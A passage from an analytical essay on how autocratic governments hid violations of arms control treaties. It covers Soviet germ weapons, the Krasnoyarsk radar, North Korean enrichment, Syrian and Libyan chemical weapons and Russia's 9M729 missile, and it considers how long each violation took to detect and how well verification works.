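The foreign ministry, under Eduard Shevardnadze, wanted to say slightly more. On 5 January 1990 it sent fifteen people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and offering to exchange some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He wrote that no accident had happened at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict all of Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day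 Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had no right to disclose anything about biological weapons to the people on his list.

The dispute lasted six days and concerned only how much to admit about an eleven-year-old accident. Nobody in these papers proposed closing the programme. Yazov's second argument would also have applied to any later attempt to tell the truth, because each denial made a later admission more embarrassing. The officials who would have to repeat the story to foreigners had the least authority to change it.

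### What Zaikov told Gorbachev

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest. They told Shevardnadze's deputy, Alexander Bessmertnykh, that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet programme. (Leitenberg puts this protest in mid-March, but Bessmertnykh's own notes support the May date.)

Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation and received a letter the next day, also addressed to Shevardnadze. Zaikov acknowledged that the Soviet Union had developed germ weapons. By 1985, he wrote, the defence ministry had twelve "recipes", meaning agents prepared as weapons, and the means to use them. This was close to the truth, as Leitenberg counts thirteen tested agents and delivery systems by 1990. But Zaikov also claimed that the United States was doing the same kind of work, and Hoffman judges that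 he put a "very selective spin" on the programme's history and activities. The letter was three pages long and could describe only a fraction of the work. Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to each other and to their president, as well as to the world.

Zaikov's admission matters more than his omissions for judging Gorbachev's responsibility. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's earlier role unclear, but from 15 May 1990 both Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had a written statement from Zaikov, a senior colleague, that the weapons existed.

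The men who managed the secret were also preparing the negotiations with Washington. The Politburo's minutes of 16 May 1990 record its approval of instructions for talks with the US secretary of state, James Baker, based on a note from six officials (CPSU Politburo, 1990). The six included Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov were apparently the only political leaders who knew everything about the germ weapons, and even Shevardnadze had trouble getting further details.

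On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, a monastery town north-east of Moscow. Baker raised the programme in the car, with only two interpreters present, and handed over a short paper on what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. Zagorsk also housed the army's virology institute, a germ-weapons laboratory that Zilinskas lists among the programme's major sites.

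Gorbachev gave the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, a vaguer answer on 8 June. "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction," he told her, according to Hoffman. The following March he suggested to Baker that the whole thing might be fantasy. John Major, Thatcher's successor, sent Gorbachev a letter in April 1991 enclosing a description of the Soviet programme.

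Some of the officials who passed on the denials knew they were false. Biopreparat and the commission overseeing the arms industry wrote the reply to the May protest, and Alibek recalled delivering it to Karpov at the foreign ministry. Karpov told him that he knew who Alibek was and that nothing in the document was true. Only Alibek reports the conversation, but it is consistent with Karpov's behaviour in January.

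### Getting ready for foreign visitors

Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July 1990 to write Shevardnadze's next reply to Baker. Their talking points survive under the title *Biological weapons*. Shevardnadze was to say that the Soviet Union was doing nothing that breached the convention, and that "we have no biological weapons". He was to add that the leadership had ordered strict compliance and was considering a law to punish anyone who broke the convention.

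Along with the lie, Moscow offered access that it had refused for years. Americans could visit any biological site named in their own memorandum, and American scientists could work there that same year. This was a considerable risk for a government with so much to hide. The officials in Zaikov's office must have thought either that they could make the buildings look innocent or that refusing would look worse than anything the visitors might find.

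Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union removed the machines that filled bomblets, the small bombs packed inside a larger one, and destroyed the stocks and the test site. It is difficult to say whether this was disarmament or concealment, because a government would have removed the same equipment whether it had decided to obey the treaty or was expecting inspectors. Concealment is suggested by the fact that research continued while the Soviet Union still declared to other treaty members that the programme was purely defensive.

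British and American experts first visited in January 1991, after long negotiations. Their hosts gave false explanations of what they were seeing, and the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived. Soviet officials had had eight months to prepare since the May protest, and more than a year since Pasechnik's defection. The visits suggest that a secretive state cannot easily make a weapons laboratory look innocent to experts, although these experts had an unusual advantage because Pasechnik, a former institute director, had told them what to look for.

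### Did Gorbachev direct the deception?

Leitenberg and Hoffman both worked from the Katayev papers but emphasise different things. Leitenberg says the papers show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme while he denied it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. Western leaders and officials pressed him or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), the British journalist Urban found it hard to believe that Gorbachev had not demanded an explanation after so many protests. Urban also reported Pasechnik's view that many high officials must have known what Biopreparat was for, because its budget was 100 million roubles a year.

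Some evidence suggests that the people who reported to Gorbachev misled him about the programme. Leitenberg himself writes that military officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and Zaikov's letter is an example of a colleague telling him only part of the truth. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, an account of a talk Hoffman gave in 2009, reports that Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman the military had promised to shut the programme down and never did. If the aide is right, Gorbachev gave an order and his generals ignored it. But the aide had reason to protect his former chief, and no published paper records the promise.

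Hoffman lists other possible explanations. Gorbachev may have thought the germ-weapons establishment too strong to confront, or wanted to concentrate on nuclear arms. He may have feared for his image as a reformer, and either he or the military may have wanted to keep something in reserve. His political position was weak by then. Food was short, several republics were demanding independence, and Germany was reunifying against the wishes of many Soviet officers. In late 1990 he turned for support to the military and the KGB, the two institutions he would have had to overrule to stop the programme.

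I think the two readings are compatible for the most part.

By May 1990 at the latest, Gorbachev knew that the programme existed and was helping to hide it. He probably did not know how much of it was still running, because the people who could have told him were running it. The documents do not establish whether he ever ordered a complete shutdown, so we cannot use this case to test whether he could have enforced one.

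Gorbachev's record on other weapons makes weakness a poor explanation for the earlier years. Soon after taking office, he rejected the arms industry's huge plan for a Soviet version of Reagan's missile defence project. He later accepted deep cuts in missiles and tanks, which the defence ministry valued far more than biological weapons, so he could overrule his generals when he chose to. But foreign governments could count missiles and tanks through satellites and inspections. If an officer kept some back, those governments might find out and embarrass Gorbachev, who would then learn of it. Foreign verification gave him a check on his own armed forces that he lacked in biology, where nobody outside the programme could count germ cultures.

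### Why the protests stayed private

In its first public compliance report, in 1984, Washington accused Moscow of keeping an offensive germ-weapons programme. The New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reproduces the passage. The Americans and British had far better evidence after Pasechnik arrived, but they became quieter. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. When the American and British governments protested in May 1990, they said they wanted no public discussion and hoped to settle the matter with Moscow.

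The Americans were afraid of damaging Gorbachev. At the Washington summit of June 1990 they realised how severe the pressure on him at home had become, according to the National Security Archive (2010). They were still negotiating with him over the future of Germany and limits on nuclear and conventional forces. A defector's account of a vast illegal programme would have given opponents of those agreements in both countries a strong argument. Germany reunified in October 1990, and within ten months the governments had signed treaties on conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear missiles. There was a real risk that publicity would have prevented this, though nobody can show that it would have.

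Because the pressure was private, Gorbachev could repeatedly deny the programme with little political damage. If Soviet records of the conversations are reliable, Bush made this easier by telling Gorbachev that he was unsure about the accusation himself. The British were firmer. Private pressure led to the visits of January 1991, which the public accusations of the 1980s had failed to achieve. But it did not end the programme. Yeltsin's government later admitted that the programme had continued until March 1992, twenty-two months after the ambassadors' protest. Even Pasechnik's name stayed out of the British press until January 1993, when Urban interviewed him.

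A public accusation might not have worked any faster. Gorbachev was already relying on the hard-liners, who could have presented it as a Western attack, and Yazov had resisted calls for openness in January 1990. A stronger criticism of the quiet approach is that it left the other treaty members without the best evidence of the largest breach in the treaty's history.

### Yeltsin's decree

Yeltsin had better reasons than Gorbachev to tell the truth. He had not presided over the programme, and he believed that the army and the KGB had deceived him over Sverdlovsk. At the end of 1991 the Americans gave his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum on the Soviet programme. At about the same time, one of Yeltsin's deputies gave him a good account of the programme. He admitted to it under American pressure after taking over in January 1992.

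Officers from the programme advised Yeltsin to continue it. On 28 February he set up a commission to oversee the end of the work, chaired by General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who had been resisting the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons. On 11 April he issued a decree banning all further offensive research. He also promised the British and Americans that he would dismiss the officers in charge, but according to Leitenberg the men who had advised him to continue kept their posts, so the decree depended on them to carry it out.

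Russian diplomats told the United Nations a few months later that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree. The British and American governments did not believe it. On 24 August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, for the US State Department, wrote to Kozyrev that parts of the programme were "in fact being continued covertly" without Yeltsin's knowledge. In the letter, which Urban obtained, they described work on mass-producing a strain of plague that could survive heat, cold and sixteen antibiotics. The source of the intelligence behind the accusation remains secret, but Pasechnik had said that the search for resistant plague was unfinished when he left in 1989, so the work could still have been going on.

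Hurd and Eagleburger may have been both well informed and tactful in blaming Yeltsin's subordinates. This allowed him to correct the problem without confessing to a lie, and their governments very much wanted him to stay in power. But Grigory Berdennikov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, supported their version when he admitted to Urban that his ministry did not really know what was happening in Biopreparat. He said that when Biopreparat's people were asked, they said no, and added, "So what can we do?"

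Urban saw the problem himself in December 1992, when he filmed at Pasechnik's former institute in St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad). By then the Russian foreign ministry had confirmed to the United Nations that offensive work had gone on there. The new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told Urban that the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons. According to Pasechnik, Sventitsky used to run the institute's chamber for testing exploding germ bombs. A colleague whispered to Urban not to believe him. Even after the president's admission and decree, a manager of a nominally civilian institute felt safe, or perhaps obliged, to contradict his own government on camera.

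Pasechnik offered a less sinister explanation for some of this behaviour. Many of his former colleagues were cynical about the work, he said, but it paid well and they saw no reason to change. Their institutes had developed without competition and had little chance in a commercial market. Ending the programme by decree threatened thousands of jobs without creating new ones, at a time when the economy was collapsing.

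Leitenberg blames Yeltsin himself, whom he calls inept and unconcerned. He thinks Yeltsin assumed that a signature would be enough and then lost interest. In compliance reports up to 1995, the American government was kinder, judging that he wanted to end the programme but had not managed to. Foreign governments could not easily tell whether Yeltsin was unwilling or unable to enforce his decree. They needed to know because pressure on him could only work if he controlled the laboratories.

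The clearance levels and cover stories that had hidden the programme from foreign spies now hid it from the Kremlin too. No parliamentary committee or independent auditor had ever examined it, so a new ruler had no outsider to send who knew what to look for. His foreign minister learned about it from the CIA. The Russian case suggests that formal authority over a secret organisation gives a leader little control if he cannot find out independently what it is doing. It does not show that a determined autocrat could never close a secret programme. Yeltsin was not a typical autocrat, because he had won an election in 1991 and by 1992 Russia had a press that could report on his failures. He also had less control over the armed forces than Brezhnev, who could probably have ended the programme by cutting off its money and arresting anyone who objected.

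### The visits after 1992

More scientists left the programme in 1992, including another from Pasechnik's old institute, and they helped the British and Americans press harder. In September, Britain, the United States and Russia signed a joint statement in Moscow. Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation and agreed to let the other two visit the defence ministry's biological sites.

Visits by foreign teams between 1992 and 1994 confirmed the British and American suspicions, but the teams never reached the main military laboratories. The statement gave Russia the right to visit Western sites in return, and Russian negotiators used this to slow the process. They insisted on settling rules, procedures and lists of definitions before anyone entered a military site, and they demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Neither demand was absurd in itself, since reciprocity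 is normal in arms control and the Russians claimed that vague rules had led the earlier visitors to make false accusations. But the talks went on for about three years without opening any of the laboratories in question, and foreign ministry officials found that the military side reversed what they had agreed.

President Clinton and his senior officials repeatedly appealed to Yeltsin. By 1996 Yeltsin had told Clinton to stop raising the subject, and the visits had ended.

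The civilian side of the programme went better. American and European money helped the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes convert to ordinary research and business, and foreign partners who worked inside them became confident that the new work was legitimate. Leitenberg adds that the programme's collapse did not spread its weapons abroad. Only a handful of Russian biologists moved to countries that worried Western governments, and none of them had worked on the weapons. The scientists needed salaries, and foreign funding seems to have done more to open these institutes than Yeltsin's decree did.

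The defence ministry's three main institutes, at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, did not need foreign money in the same way and did not let foreigners in. The Bangor Daily News reported in 2012 that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the institutes still stored microbes from the weapons programme. This is an inference, and defensive research could also explain such a collection.

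### Russia's position today

Moscow has since taken back Yeltsin's admission. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the later official position is that the Soviet Union never had an offensive germ-weapons programme. That undercuts Yeltsin's concession about Sverdlovsk and returns the government to Yazov's position of January 1990, when he denied both the accident and the weapons. In the second half of the 1990s, some of the generals who had run the programme revived old Soviet accusations that the United States had used germ weapons. Leitenberg found that those accusations were fabricated.

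The US government maintains that Russia is breaking the treaty. In a compliance report published after the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the State Department found that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to meet their commitments on biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. A US government finding is weaker evidence than a defector's testimony or a visit. The US was broadly right about the Soviet programme in the 1980s but wrong about yellow rain.

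Alibek's evidence is now old, and his statements seem to conflict. Smithson cites his claim that Russia kept an offensive programme because it considered germ weapons useful in mountain warfare and some other kinds of fighting. But Alibek and Handelman state at the start of their memoir that Russia had destroyed its stockpile. Both could be true, since a state can destroy its weapons and continue the research. Leitenberg concludes that nobody outside Russia knows whether or when the programme closed for good.

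## Have other autocracies broken weapons agreements in secret?

The BWC had no inspectors, but autocracies have also broken agreements that other states monitored with satellites, inspectors or both. Five of these violations, by the Soviet Union, North Korea, Syria, Libya and Russia, stayed hidden for anything from a year or two to more than a decade.

### A radar too large to hide

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. The Americans reasoned that neither side would strike first if it could not block the other's retaliation. A national defence would need very large radars, which took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build, so the treaty restricted these in particular. Early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward.

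*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the Soviet Union broke this rule. Its leadership reportedly decided in 1979 to put an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Construction began in 1981 or 1982, and American intelligence found the site in July 1983. The larger of its two main buildings eventually stood more than 80 metres tall. The Americans had expected to spot such a project almost at once, but they had no particular reason to search that region.

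Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They could use this excuse because, during the negotiations, Moscow had refused an American request for advance notice of every large radar. But the radar's design, location and direction were poorly suited to space tracking, and even critics of the Reagan administration's compliance policy found the explanation unconvincing.

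The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet missile-warning network. Some Pentagon officials suspected that it was also meant to guide a forbidden national missile defence. Former Soviet officials have said that Krasnoyarsk was chosen to save money, because a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost at great expense. They knew that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar quickly, but thought Washington would treat the violation as a technicality. If this is true, the Soviet leaders lied about the radar's purpose but never expected to hide its existence.

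For six years the United States insisted that the radar be demolished. Gorbachev offered to stop construction if the Americans stopped modernising their radars in Greenland and Britain. He later offered to remove the equipment if they promised not to leave the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 he agreed to demolish it without conditions, and in October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation". Pasechnik defected to Britain that same month, but Gorbachev, who had admitted the violation that American satellites could photograph, kept denying the germ-weapons programme for nearly two more years.

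Shevardnadze also claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about the radar from the military. Koch and colleagues do not believe him. The Politburo had reportedly approved the site on a joint proposal from the defence ministry and two other bodies, and in 1987 Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum on how to negotiate about the radar. A leader whose government has been caught cheating has a motive to blame his officers, so such a claim is weak evidence unless documents support it.

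The Americans imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. In March 1987 President Reagan said that future agreements depended on compliance with past ones, but nine months later he signed a new missile treaty with the radar still standing. His successor required progress on dismantling it before the next treaty, on long-range weapons, could be completed. Koch and colleagues credit the outcome to steady American pressure and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. Of the four disputes they studied, this was the only one that ended in compliance without a war.

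### North Korea's second route to a bomb

A country can fuel a nuclear bomb with plutonium made in a reactor or with enriched uranium, usually produced in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and secretly tried both. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) credits inspectors with discovering the first breach. When North Korea let the IAEA in under a safeguards agreement in 1992, the agency's initial inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had reported.

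In 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It also promised to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out uranium enrichment. The plants stayed frozen while IAEA inspectors monitored them, until the end of 2002.

During the same years, North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology, much of it from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American intelligence agencies inferred largely from such purchases that North Korea had an enrichment programme, and in October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about it in Pyongyang. The diplomats said that the officials had admitted the programme, which North Korea then denied. The agreement collapsed within months. The United States stopped supplying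 fuel oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

A state's purchases can show that it wants centrifuges, but not how many it has running. In 2007 American intelligence officials said they had only moderate confidence that North Korea had a production-scale enrichment programme. The doubt lasted until November 2010, when North Korea showed an American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall at Yongbyon containing about 2,000 centrifuges. Nobody outside the country knows exactly when the programme started. If it started in the second half of the 1990s, as most accounts suppose, the United States took roughly five years to make an accusation, and proof took more than ten years to emerge.

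A centrifuge hall looks much like any other factory from above. Enrichment leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can detect, but only if they get close enough to take samples, and the inspectors at Yongbyon were there to watch the frozen plutonium plants. North Korea therefore obeyed the restriction that inspectors were monitoring while breaking another out of their sight. Baker thinks the agreement probably still slowed the country's progress towards a bomb, because it complied with much of the agreement for years.

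### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and President Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to prevent them. The treaty came into force for Syria on 14 October. *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the removal of the declared chemicals in 2014 and confirms that all of them have since been destroyed (OPCW, 2025).

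That was real disarmament, but the declaration was incomplete, as inspectors soon suspected. The OPCW's director-general complained in 2016 that many Syrian answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. Whenever the inspectors disproved one explanation, Syria offered another. By 2021 it had amended its declaration 17 times, and 20 issues remained open, according to an earlier Al-Bab article (2021).

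Meanwhile the air force dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in March and April 2017, more than three years after Syria had promised to give up all its chemical weapons. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for the Khan Shaykhun attack in October 2017, and in 2020 OPCW investigators reached the same conclusion about Ltamenah. Syria had therefore either kept some sarin or made more. The investigators could not say where it was, because Assad's government controlled access to the sites. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

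The weapons turned up only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa opened places that inspectors had never been able to enter. In May 2026 Syrian teams working with the OPCW found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it, according to a Reuters report quoted by Al-Bab (2026). Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that the bombs were of the type dropped in 2017, and that some of the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 other sites may have been connected to the programme.

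Syria amended its declaration again in June, adding a production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs. Inspectors are still searching, and in early November they identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports. Syria has now handed over more than 100,000 pages of records.

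Russia, Assad's ally, told the UN Security Council in September that it had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against him, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has something to gain from blaming the old one, and the OPCW restored its rights in July. But OPCW investigators had linked these types of munition to the 2017 attacks years before al-Sharaa took power, so he could not have invented the connection. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. It is much harder to believe that the government forgot a production plant than that its army lost track of some empty bombs in a civil war, and the sarin attacks of 2017 rule out an innocent explanation for the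 declaration as a whole.

The inspectors in Syria accomplished more than the late discovery suggests. They found early on that the government's declaration was unreliable, and they removed most of the arsenal during the war. But they could not force the government to open a site it wanted closed.

### Libya's undeclared shells

After secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and destroyed more than 3,500 empty bombs almost immediately. Western governments cited Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament.

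Gaddafi was overthrown and killed in 2011. That November, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons that Libya had left out of its 2004 declaration, and inspectors confirmed this in January 2012. The weapons were a small quantity of mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells designed to carry it. Libya finished destroying them two years later. The violation had lasted almost eight years, and the OPCW had been inspecting Libya's declared stocks for most of that time.

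The hidden stock was small compared with what Libya had given up, and no published order shows why it was missing from the declaration. Gaddafi may have wanted a reserve, officers may have kept the shells without telling him, or nobody may have kept proper records of them. Libya is the only one of the five cases in which disobedience or disorder is a serious explanation.

### A Russian missile and a denial

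The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all US and Soviet missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres that were launched from the ground, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. In 2018, the US Director of National Intelligence said that Russia had exploited this exception to disguise its tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729. According to his statement, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a ground-launched missile with a banned range.

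The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014, 26 years after the treaty took effect. Baker, drawing on the same intelligence statement, estimates that the accusation came about five years after development began. That may be too short, because the statement traced development to the mid-2000s. Five years does fit the flight tests, which started later that decade. The flight tests are also a fairer starting point for measuring the delay, because the treaty prohibited producing and flight-testing such missiles but not designing them.

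Moscow has always denied the violation. Its officials first said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington made the missile's Russian designation public in 2017, they acknowledged that it existed but insisted that it could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 the defence ministry displayed the missile's launch container to foreign officers and journalists. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range from its container. Russia also accused the United States of violations. One accusation, which Baker calls tenuous, was that American armed drones counted as banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

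Foreigners who have not seen the classified evidence have to decide how far to trust American intelligence. America's NATO allies had access to at least some of it and did not formally endorse the charge until December 2018. In each of the other four cases, the accused government or its successor eventually confirmed the main facts. Russia has not, so the case against it is strong but less certain.

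### How long each violation stayed hidden

The table counts from the estimated date of the first forbidden act and includes the Soviet germ weapons for comparison. Where evidence emerged in two stages, the table lists both.

| Violation | Began | Convincing evidence | Detection lag | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons (BWC) | March 1975 | October 1989 | 14 years 7 months | Defector |
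| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | 1 to 2 years | Satellite |
| North Korean enrichment (NPT, Agreed Framework) | Probably late 1990s | 2002 for US intelligence; plant seen in 2010 | About 5 years; more than 10 for proof | Intelligence on purchases; North Korea's own display |
| Syrian chemical weapons (CWC) | October 2013 | Sarin attacks attributed 2017 to 2020; weapons found May 2026 | 4 to 7 years; 12 years 7 months for the weapons | Inspectors and investigators; change of regime |
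| Libyan chemical weapons (CWC) | Early 2004 | November 2011 | Almost 8 years | Change of regime |
| Russian 9M729 missile (INF Treaty) | Late 2000s, first flight tests | 2013 for US intelligence; NATO agreed in 2018 | About 5 years; about 10 for allies | Intelligence on flight tests |

Other governments discovered the radar quickly because the Soviet Union could not build it indoors or make it smaller. A new missile is easier to hide on the ground, but its developers have to test it in flight, where foreign radars and satellites can track it. Nuclear explosions are even easier to detect. Baker notes that an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

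The violations that lasted longest involved weapons or equipment that fit inside ordinary buildings. A shed can hold several hundred shells, and neither a centrifuge hall nor a germ laboratory has to look military. Outsiders learned about these violations from a defector, from purchase records, or from a new government that opened the old one's depots. Sarin is a partial exception, because Syria revealed that it had some by using it.

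Early detection did not necessarily end a violation. Moscow kept its radar for six years after the Americans found it, North Korea built bombs after it was accused, and Russia kept deploying its missile until the treaty collapsed. Detecting a violation early gives other states time to respond, but they still need an effective response.

### Why Moscow destroyed its missiles and kept its germs

The Soviet Union also kept agreements. Its best-documented compliance was with the INF Treaty, while its germ-weapons programme was running. The treaty came into force in June 1988, and American inspectors were soon at Soviet missile bases counting the weapons that Moscow had promised to destroy. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

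Baker explains that the two sides exchanged lists of where every banned missile and launcher was, and kept the lists up to date. Inspectors visited the declared sites, using methods as simple as counting missiles and measuring their length. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. The inspectors had no right to search for secret bases, so both governments relied on satellites and spies for that. A hidden force would have been hard to maintain because its missiles would have needed test flights. The treaty also banned the whole class of missile, so a single new one seen in the open would have proved a violation.

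Soviet compliance was imperfect. In 1990, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some SS-23s, a type of missile that the treaty banned. Moscow had transferred the missiles to these allies and not mentioned them during the negotiations. It said this was legal because the transfers came before the treaty and the missiles no longer belonged to the Soviet Union. Washington accused it of negotiating in bad faith. Still, the transfers involved several dozen missiles, while the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 1,800 under foreign supervision.

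The two programmes had the same ruler, defence ministry and secret police, so the form of government cannot explain why Moscow obeyed one treaty and broke the other. Verification is the obvious difference, since the Americans would probably have caught a large violation of the INF Treaty.

Verification cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Gorbachev chose to accept inspectors, whom earlier Soviet governments had rejected as spies. He wanted the missile treaty, which also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in minutes, and a leader who intends to keep an agreement has less reason to fear inspection. But Brezhnev had signed the BWC in bad faith. The two leaders' initial intentions therefore probably explain some of the difference in compliance.

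The Soviet leaders apparently expected the Americans to see the Krasnoyarsk radar and built it anyway, because they expected the consequences to be minor. The case helps show that the prospect of detection deters a government only if it also fears the consequences.

The later history of the INF Treaty is more suggestive. Its inspections ended in 2001 after thirteen years, as the treaty provided, and within about a decade Russia was testing the 9M729. Koch and colleagues conclude that the negotiators should not have let inspections lapse in a treaty of unlimited duration. This is reasonable, but the end of inspections may not have caused the violation. By then Russia had a new president and worse relations with Washington, and countries near its borders were building missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so they might also have missed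 a cruise missile developed elsewhere.

### What Baker found about nuclear verification

Baker's review is the most systematic attempt to work out how often nuclear verification has failed. He examined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely adopted verification system had no known major failure. It had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating and had detected all of them.

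The older, weaker inspection systems did worse. Under standard NPT safeguards, IAEA inspectors mainly check the nuclear facilities that a country has declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under these rules without the agency noticing. But Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state diverting enough material for a weapon from a plant that inspectors were monitoring. He also counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were NPT members, none of which obtained one before leaving the treaty.

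The IAEA introduced stronger rules, the Additional Protocol, in the 1990s, after Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite inspections. States that accept the protocol must report more of their nuclear activity, and inspectors can visit a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice. But inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker studied four countries in which the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be secret. The agency's ordinary procedures did not start any of these investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because foreign intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, it had special powers that the Security Council had imposed after the Gulf War.

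The clean record Baker reports for the strongest verification systems is encouraging but based on very few tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while the Additional Protocol applied to it. Inspectors detected undeclared nuclear material there, and Iran later stopped applying the protocol. States choose whether to accept the protocol, and a government planning to cheat has good reason to refuse. The states that accept it may therefore be unusually honest, in which case the record would make inspections look more effective than they are.

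The 9M729 case is also a doubtful success for the INF Treaty's verification system, because inspections had ended years earlier and it was American intelligence that detected the violation. This took about five years by Baker's own count. He considers that adequate because Russia had gained little by then. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet force that the treaty had eliminated. Whether five years is fast enough depends on how quickly a violation becomes dangerous.

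### What the list leaves out

The average lag in the table is probably too short, because the table leaves out the best-hidden programmes, which nobody has discovered yet. Both chemical cases came fully to light because a dictator fell. If Gaddafi had died in office, his shells might still be secret.

Baker gives reasons to think few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. Governments want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and a bomb that nobody knows about provides neither. New leaders have also revealed what their predecessors hid. The first reason does not apply to weapons whose value lies in surprise, which may have included the Soviet Union's germ weapons. Baker's relatively hopeful conclusion about nuclear weapons may therefore not extend to other kinds.

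The list also leaves out cases of compliance, which give historians little to write about, while a scandal produces hearings, memoirs and declassified files. All seven of the states that Baker counts as pursuing nuclear weapons inside the NPT were autocracies at the time, but dozens of other autocracies belonged to the treaty and are not known to have tried. Parties to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, including the Soviet Union, also seem to have kept it, although one incident in 1979 is disputed.

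Koch and colleagues conclude from their four cases that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheating than democratic ones. They may be right, but their cases cannot establish it. They chose only agreements that somebody had broken, which they acknowledge could skew the sample. One of the four cases, Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, also began under an elected government. Comparing the two kinds of government would require counting the agreements each had kept as well as those each had broken.

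## Can a secretive government prove that it has complied?

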